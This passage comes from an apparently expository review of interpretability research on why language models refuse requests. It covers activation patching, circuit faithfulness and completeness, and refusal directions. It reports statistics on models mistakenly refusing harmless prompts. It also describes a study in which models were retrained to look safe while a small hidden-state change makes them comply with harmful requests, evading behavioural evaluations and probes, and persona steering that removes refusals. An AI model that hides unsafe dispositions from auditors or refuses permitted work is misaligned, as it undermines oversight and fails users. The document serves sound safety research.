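The score measures when refusal words become likely, but the model could decide long before it starts to answer. Halfway through a chain of thought, a model is usually in the middle of a sentence, where "Sorry" is an unlikely next word even if the model is about to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that the reasoning influences whether a model refuses.

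Weng and colleagues also compared harmless XSTest prompts that three models refused with ones they answered. On average, the refused prompts had stronger harm signals in the attention blocks, though weaker than those of openly harmful requests. A mistaken refusal may therefore begin when a harmless prompt partly triggers these signals, but an average cannot show whether that happened with the Python question.

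### Copying attention outputs and resetting MLP blocks

To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched sentence structures. They copied the outputs of selected attention blocks from one prompt into the run on the other, at the position just before the response. Then they repeated the copy while resetting selected later MLP blocks to their original outputs. As a control, they reset the same number of randomly chosen later MLP blocks instead. The table shows how much of the copy's effect on the refusal score each reset removed, with reasoning switched off:

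| Model | Copied from | Selected MLP blocks | Random MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful prompt | 64.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful prompt | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompt | 69.3% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Harmful prompt | 82.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Harmless prompt | 86.6% | 84.4% |

In a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the selected blocks removed only 19% and 11%. Copying harmless outputs into Llama had no clear effect to begin with.

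A further control on 50 new pairs reset attention blocks in the same later layers. On Qwen3-8B, this increased the effect by 34.6%, while resetting the MLP blocks removed 79.4% of it. On Gemma, the two resets removed 19.2% and 82.8% respectively. On Llama, resetting attention blocks increased the effect by 15.4%, while resetting MLP blocks removed 26.5%. This is good evidence that the effect of the copied attention outputs passes mainly through MLP blocks in Qwen3-8B and Gemma. It is weaker evidence about which MLP blocks are involved, since resetting random ones on Gemma removed nearly as much of the effect.

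Llama's 26.5% is also far below the 64.4% in the first experiment. The second experiment used different layers and combined both directions of copying, so the share that passes through the MLP blocks depends on the experimental setup as well as the model.

The researchers also let the models write complete responses. The table shows how many of the 100 harmless prompts each model refused, and how many of the 100 harmful prompts it answered, first in the original run, then after copying, and finally after copying and resetting:

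| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 → 24 → 14 | 8 → 10 → 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 → 39 → 14 | 7 → 16 → 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 → 29 → 31 | 2 → 2 → 3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 → 58 → 16 | 4 → 22 → 5 |

Gemma refused 44 more harmless prompts after the copy, and the reset undid nearly all of this increase. For most of those prompts, the experiment supports the counterfactual claim that the model would have refused if these attention blocks had contained the harmful twin's outputs.

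Explaining an actual refusal requires the opposite claim, that the model would have answered if the harmless twin's outputs had been copied in. The evidence for this claim is much weaker. Even Gemma still refused 78 of the 100 harmful prompts after the copy, so the claim is false for most of its refusals. With reasoning switched on, copying changed hardly any verdicts in either direction.

Chu and colleagues found the same imbalance in a smaller part of the model. An attention block consists of several heads, each of which computes its own weighted average. The researchers selected heads that attend more to a harmful word than to its harmless replacement, exchanged the outputs of these heads between twins, and measured the effect on later heads that promote refusal. In five of six models, copying the harmful outputs into the harmless run closed 39% to 71% of the gap between the two runs,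 while copying in the other direction closed only 20% to 35%. The exception was Llama 3, where the figures were 18% and 0.7%.

This experiment changed only the output of the selected heads, so a common cause earlier in the model cannot explain the result. But it measured the activity of other heads, not whether copying changed the model's verdict.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, did look at verdicts. They studied harmless requests involving alarming text, such as translating into French a question about making chlorine gas, which Llama-3.1-8B often refuses. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt that the model answered into one that it refused. The most effective heads each reversed 3 of 49 mistaken refusals, and none of the 15 heads reversed any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. An explanation that attributed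 the mistaken refusals to one of these heads would be wrong in nearly every case. They conclude that refusals depend on many parts of the model, but they treat this as an indication rather than a precise estimate because there were so few reversals.

### A score made of refusal words

Weng and colleagues' main results depend on which words they put in their refusal and helpful lists. The refusal list contains "I", "Sorry", "cannot", "unable" and similar words, and the helpful list contains words such as "Sure", "Here", "First" and "Step". "I" may not belong on the refusal list, because a helpful reply can begin with "I recommend".

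They therefore repeated several analyses on three models with three other lists. One list followed the method of Arditi and colleagues, and the other two were drawn from words that distinguished each model's refusals from its answers in responses to separate prompts. Refusal writing by MLP blocks was greater in the chat model than in the base model in all 12 combinations of model and list, and it exceeded refusal writing by attention blocks in 11. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the longest list of its own words, where refusal writing was slightly higher for attention blocks (7.73) than for MLP blocks (7.16).

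So the general pattern does not depend on one list. Weng and colleagues did not repeat the copy-and-reset experiment with the other lists, but the complete responses from that experiment provide a separate check. Refusals on Qwen3-8B and Gemma changed broadly in line with the score.

Choosing better words for the lists would not fix a limitation they share, which is that a block scores high on this kind of measure for making a refusal word readable. An earlier block might determine the verdict in a form that only later layers translate into words, and it would score low. The title's claim that attention sees and the MLP refuses may therefore partly describe where refusals turn into words.

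### Other differences between the twins

The prompts in a minimal pair may differ in more than harm. Replacing "bomb" with "model" makes the request harmless, but it also removes an alarming word and changes the subject. If copying a state from the harmless run makes the model answer, any of these differences could be responsible. Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites kept the form of harmful prompts, but their odd wording created a similar problem.

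Additional twin prompts can separate the possibilities. "Explain how to make a bath bomb using everyday items" is harmless but keeps the word "bomb". If the model answers it, and copying its last-token state into the run on the original request makes the model answer that request too, the absence of "bomb" cannot be the reason. A second control would copy the state between two harmful prompts on different subjects. If harm is what matters, the model should still refuse.

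Researchers also need a common scale to compare effects between pairs. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) subtracts the score of the most likely helpful word from that of the most likely refusal word, then scales the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the copy fully reproduces the twin's result. If the difference is 3 for a harmful prompt and −1 for its twin, and the copy lowers the harmful prompt's difference to 1, the effect is 0.5. The model might still refuse at that point, so an effect of 0.5 does not mean that what was copied is half the cause of the refusal.

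### Several changes that reverse one verdict

Many counterfactual claims may be true of the same verdict. The model might answer the Python question if the user replaced "kill" with "stop", replaced "Python" with "Linux", or added "on my laptop". Each claim would be faithful in the narrow sense that the model would behave as described.

The two counterfactuals are not equally useful. From the first, a user learns only to avoid the word "kill", while the second suggests to a developer that the model misunderstands "Python". A company that wanted the refusal to look reasonable could report only the first, since "kill" seems like a sensible word to react to. Reporting only the most plausible counterfactual can mislead people much as an unfaithful explanation does, even if the counterfactual is true.

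The same thing happens inside the model. Copying the twin's state at either layer 12 or layer 20 may reverse the verdict, but the state at layer 20 may be a later stage of the same process rather than a second cause. Resetting the parts between the two layers, as in the mediation example, can help distinguish these possibilities.

### Whether single-case claims can be checked

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about a model's response to a particular prompt remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems to conflict with Vig and colleagues' point that researchers can rerun a model under any condition they like.

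The disagreement mostly disappears once the claim is precise. A researcher can test the claim "With the state from the Linux question at layer 15, the model would have answered the Python question" by running the model with that state. If the random choices are fixed, the result shows whether the claim is true for that prompt. Vig and colleagues are right that such tests are easier with models than with patients.

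"The model would have answered if it had not judged the request harmful" is a different kind of claim. To test it, a researcher must change the model's judgement of harm and hold everything else fixed, which requires knowing which internal values represent that judgement. Joshi and colleagues give a parallel case in which sentiment and topic always change together in the available examples, so no analysis of those examples can separate the two. Similarly, if every harmless version of a request is also less violent than the original, no analysis of those pairs can separate harm from violence.

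Controlled supervision would use some examples in which harm varies while violence, subject and wording stay the same, and others in which those vary while harm does not. If states from twenty different harmless twins all made the model answer the Python question, and states from harmful prompts with the same differences in wording did not, that would be good evidence that harm was the relevant difference in this refusal. But the evidence would come mostly from the other prompts, so an explanation of one verdict that mentions harm still depends on how the model behaves across many prompts.

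## Whether an explanation is complete and whether it is the only one

An explanation may include a real cause of a refusal but leave out other causes, or parts of the model that would take over if that cause were missing. Several explanations may also fit the same evidence. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

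### Three criteria for a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced this mostly to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others direct attention away from "John", and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

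Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average margin by which the correct name outscores the wrong one. To measure F(C), Wang and colleagues leave the circuit running and replace the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences. C∖K is the circuit without the parts in K, and M∖K is the model without them. The criteria are:

- Match: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour.
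- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C, so the circuit and the model still match after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part v in C, there is a subset K of the other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so no part is idle.

Wang and colleagues call the first criterion faithfulness. It is narrower than what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by the term, because a circuit can produce the right output without including everything the model used.

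### A refusal mechanism with a backup

Suppose a chat model has a part D that detects harm and two parts, A and B, that can turn D's signal into a refusal. A normally does this, and B becomes active only if A is missing. The refusal score is 4 when the model refuses and 0 when it answers. A researcher finds D and A, and proposes them as the circuit:

| Parts removed (K) | Circuit without K | Model without K | Difference |
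|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| D and A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit passes the match test perfectly. It fails the completeness test because, without A, the model still refuses and the circuit does not.

Adding B to the circuit fixes this. The larger circuit also passes the minimality test because removing B lowers the score from 4 to 0 once A has been removed, even though removing B alone changes nothing. A part that only formats the reply would fail the test because removing it never changes the score.

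*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a weaker definition of completeness, in which a circuit is complete if removing all of it has the same effect as removing the whole model. The circuit of D and A passes this test because B does nothing without a signal from D. Researchers who call a circuit complete therefore need to state which test they used.

GPT-2 Small has backups too. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers, the margin for the correct name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The final circuit includes eight of these backup heads. The full model's margin was 3.56, and the circuit's differed by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. A smaller circuit without the backups differed by only 0.1, but removing random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete.

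The full circuit passed the tests with random sets and with whole groups of heads. It failed when the researchers built sets one head at a time to find the largest difference, which reached 3.09. They could not test every subset, since 26 heads have about 67 million. They also left the MLP blocks running throughout, so the criteria do not measure what those blocks contribute.

### Whether a dormant backup belongs in the explanation

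In the invented model, B does nothing during an ordinary refusal, so it is correct to say that D and A produced the refusal. But the model would still have refused without A, which means an engineer could not stop mistaken refusals by disabling A. The comment with two insults is different because the classifier reacted to both words in the same run, and an explanation that names only one leaves out part of what the classifier reacted to.

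Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measurements of single parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method measures the effect of removing each part, first with the main parts present and then without them, and ranks the parts by how much the effect grows. In the invented model, the effect of removing B grows from 0 to 4, while the effect of removing an irrelevant part stays at 0.

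In GPT-2 Small, this ranking identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, AUROC fell to about 0.40, so general disturbance can't explain the result. Adding the heads they found to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, leaving about half the gap. The method also requires researchers to already know the main parts.

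### Scores that depend on how researchers remove parts

Researchers remove a part by replacing its output with zeros, an average over many prompts, or the output from another prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this choice can change a circuit's score considerably. They retested the circuit that had recovered 87% of GPT-2's margin. Using outputs from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, in one version to a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's margin for the correct name was larger than the full model's.

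The share of a model's score that a circuit recovers can depend on whether the scores are averaged before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose a model's refusal scores on two requests are 4 and 1, and a circuit's scores are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average score. But it recovers 75% on one request and 200% on the other, and these percentages average 137.5%. The circuit is wrong about both requests, which can't be seen from either the 100% or the 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2, where a circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An average score is therefore weak support for an explanation of one particular refusal.

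Miller and colleagues argue that how parts of a model are removed partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Suppose a researcher tests a refusal circuit by replacing the parts outside it with their averages over ordinary chat requests. The averages preserve what those requests have in common, including the information that a user is asking a chatbot for something, so the circuit only has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Replacing those parts with zeros deletes this shared information, and the circuit may also have to supply it. Both tests are legitimate, but they can favour different circuits.

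In later studies, some findings survived a change of method and others did not, so researchers have to check each one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits using outputs from altered prompts. When the researchers used averages instead, two circuits for completing code documentation dropped to zero accuracy, while a similar circuit in another model still scored 0.92. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to add 1 to every sum. There, by contrast, the result was the same under three methods: removing a few attention heads made the model give the ordinary sums.

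A higher score does not necessarily mean a better circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that using outputs from other prompts made good scores easier to get but produced unsatisfying circuits, while using averages produced more complete ones. The paper also states that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps internal values wherever the explanation treats them as interchangeable.

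### Different circuits for the same refusals

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, looked for refusal circuits in three base models, which refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. They searched for a small set of MLP neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks, that would produce refusals by itself while the remaining neurons produced none. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the neurons. These are the refusal rates on harmful requests from a dataset that played no part in the search:

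| Model | Whole model | Circuit only | Model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | 100% | 0% |

Yu and colleagues call these circuits functionally complete. The circuits can produce refusals, and the models stop refusing without them. But they fail the match test because they refuse every request, while the models refuse fewer than half. A circuit that refused everything, including the question about the Python process, would get the same results in this table. An explanation based on these circuits would therefore leave out whatever makes the models answer the other requests.

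The circuits are also not unique. Separate searches in the same version of Llama-3-8B found circuits that could each produce refusals, but pairs of these circuits shared on average only 26% of their combined neurons. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 neurons each would share about 41.

Low overlap does not prove that the model has several ways of refusing. Suppose either of two connections is enough to carry a signal from D to the output. One search may keep the first connection and another search the second, although the model computes the same thing in both cases. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found this pattern in a task where the model has to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common words looked different,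 but the connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

To check their tests, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests correctly detected separate mechanisms. So the best way to compare two refusal circuits is to run each on the requests used to find the other, which is much more informative than comparing lists of neurons.

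The circuit found also depends on the search method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two methods on six tasks that did not involve refusals. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23%, while one method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56%. With that method, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The circuits were necessary largely because they contained parts the model needed across tasks. If removing a proposed refusal circuit also ruined a model's arithmetic, the circuit would explain little about refusal in particular.

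Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but they varied between examples. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. A list of the neurons that usually matter may therefore omit most of those that mattered in a single case.

Even an exhaustive search may leave more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested every candidate explanation of some tiny networks that compute simple logical functions. Several circuits reproduced each network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network. Circuits are also only one way to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions work from the 1990s that described networks as machines moving between a small number of states. According to Joshi and colleagues,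 evidence generally identifies a class of explanations that fit equally well, and choosing one takes further evidence or assumptions.

### More than one direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues did not show that their refusal direction was the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several in models from three families. Every model they tested had sets of up to five directions at right angles to each other, and any mixture of the directions in a set also affected refusal.

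Directions at right angles can still influence each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one such direction, another became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged throughout the model. Several directions passed this test to a good approximation and still affected refusal. In one model, removing several of them together affected refusal more than removing one, which suggests that they contribute separately.

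This is good evidence that a single direction is not the only way to change refusals, but weaker evidence about how models normally refuse. The researchers selected the directions for their effects, so some may work through pathways that are inactive in ordinary runs. They also used the same target replies to find all of the directions, and acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Llorente-Saguer found two directions for detecting harm, 73 degrees apart, and it is similarly unclear which one a model uses.

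Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance. Some concern safety, such as requests for help with crimes, while others concern missing information or tasks the model cannot do. Each category had its own direction, typically 53 to 66 degrees from the others. But adding any of these directions had much the same effect on refusal rates, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

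Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. But at the strengths they report, the models refused nearly everything, which would hide many differences between the directions. Removing directions revealed more. Without the safety direction, models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined about 30% to 50% of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

The one-direction account therefore still holds as a claim about control, because changing one direction is often enough to turn safety refusals on or off. This does not imply that all refusals have the same cause, or that the direction contains the reason for any of them. If a model refuses the Python question, a high value along the refusal direction would not show whether the model classified the request as dangerous or lacked a detail it needed.

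### Models that refuse alike but differ inside

Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption is that models that make the same predictions reason the same way. To challenge this, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, retrained three small chat models to keep refusing harmful requests while their internal states moved closer to those of a model trained to comply. The retrained models were at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests and answered harmless ones about as often. A small, fixed change to the hidden states made the retrained models comply with harmful requests, but left the originals' behaviour mostly the same.

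A probe trained to separate refusals from compliant replies in the original model worked almost perfectly on both versions, so it did not reveal the difference between them. Someone who explained the refusals by this separation would give the same explanation for two models that respond very differently to the same internal change. The explanation would leave out that response, which matters most to an auditor who wants to know how secure the refusals are.

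These models do not strictly refute the model assumption, because they might differ on untested prompts. But researchers can compare models only on a sample of prompts, so agreement on the sample is poor evidence that the models work the same way. Jiang and colleagues present their models as proof that such cases are possible and do not claim that ordinary training produces them.

What researchers can learn about a model depends on the tests available to them. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. Only someone with a magnet can tell them apart.

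### Causes before and after the refusal direction

An explanation that starts at the refusal direction does not show what produced the value along it, and it may omit something that determines whether that value affects the reply. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied one candidate, the model's persona (the character it adopts in conversation). They computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the hidden states of two chat models. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5-7B. More than half of Llama's replies were degenerate, for example incoherent, so the model had not simply become willing to help.

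The persona direction was nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply cancel the refusal signal. Llama still refused only 2.6% of requests when Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at an early layer, but it refused 43% to 66% when they added it at late layers instead. They conclude that the persona acts after the model has formed a refusal signal and determines whether the model expresses it.

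On this account, persona lets the refusal signal through but does not set it, although the paper's title might suggest that it does. Zhong and Li cite earlier work in which features of a request's content feed into the refusal direction. A full explanation would then need to include the content that produces the signal, the signal itself, and the persona.

Their main evidence is weaker than it looks. Removing the persona direction brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction did not help. But they removed the persona direction at the same layer where they had just added it, which largely undid their own intervention. The result shows that an artificially strong persona signal can block refusals, but not how much persona matters in ordinary conversations.

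When Röttger and colleagues removed Llama 2's system prompt, the model's behaviour supported the broader point that the request is only part of the explanation.

### Which inputs an explanation covers

An explanation can be faithful on the inputs researchers tested and fail on others. Wang and colleagues' explanation of how GPT-2 chooses between two names depends on only one name being repeated, so they made both names appear twice by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the usual sentences. Adding a sentence about John, whose name was already repeated, did not have this effect.

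The circuit helped the researchers predict a new kind of error, which counts in its favour. But the heads that normally direct attention away from "John" also attended to the second "Mary", which the original account did not cover. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score depended even on which of the two names came first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that scores also changed when researchers found a circuit with one sentence form and tested it on another.

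The explanation that a model detected harm and then refused may be right for an English request, but it has little support for a Yoruba one, because Ifebi and colleagues' probes did so poorly in Yoruba. The input's format can matter as well as its language. Zhao and colleagues' models refused far fewer harmful requests without the markers that normally follow a user's message.

A single overall score can hide these limits. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts whether a model refuses on all 900 English prompts in a test but on only 50 of 100 Yoruba prompts. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but it does no better than chance on the Yoruba prompts. Researchers should therefore report results separately for each group and limit their claims to the groups they tested. For example, others can check the claim that "in Llama-3.1-8B, removing this direction stops most safety refusals of single English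 requests in the standard chat format." The broader claim that "this direction causes refusal" covers every language, format and reason for refusing, and no study has tested all of them.

### An explanation as large as the model

One could object that completeness is the wrong goal, because only the model itself is a fully complete explanation. Miller and colleagues cite a similar argument by Lee Sharkey. The whole network trivially passes the match and completeness tests, so a good circuit has to balance performance on those tests against simplicity. The minimality test excludes parts that have no effect, but it does not guarantee a small circuit. If thousands of parts each make a real difference to refusals, a circuit that passes all three tests will have thousands of parts.

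Treating completeness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do for faithfulness, avoids this problem. Researchers can report how large an explanation is, how much of the behaviour it accounts for and where it fails. Suppose 5 parts account for 80% of a model's refusals, and 50 parts account for 95%. The shorter explanation may be better for most readers, but an engineer who wants to fix mistaken refusals would find it useless if the missing 20% includes nearly all of them.

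How complete an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that researchers might not need a unique explanation if the one they have lets them predict or control the model. Joshi and colleagues accept that practical success matters, but want researchers to state when it should carry over to new conditions. Otherwise, researchers could call any explanation good enough after seeing where it works. Choosing the predictions and the acceptable error rate before the test would prevent this.

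A user who asks why a model refused the Python question may need only one counterfactual, such as "It would have answered if you had written 'stop'". This can be true and useful even if it does not explain the model's other refusals. An auditor who wants to know whether refusals are secure needs to know what happens when parts of the mechanism fail. An engineer who plans to disable A needs an explanation that includes B, but it does not have to cover how the model words its apology.
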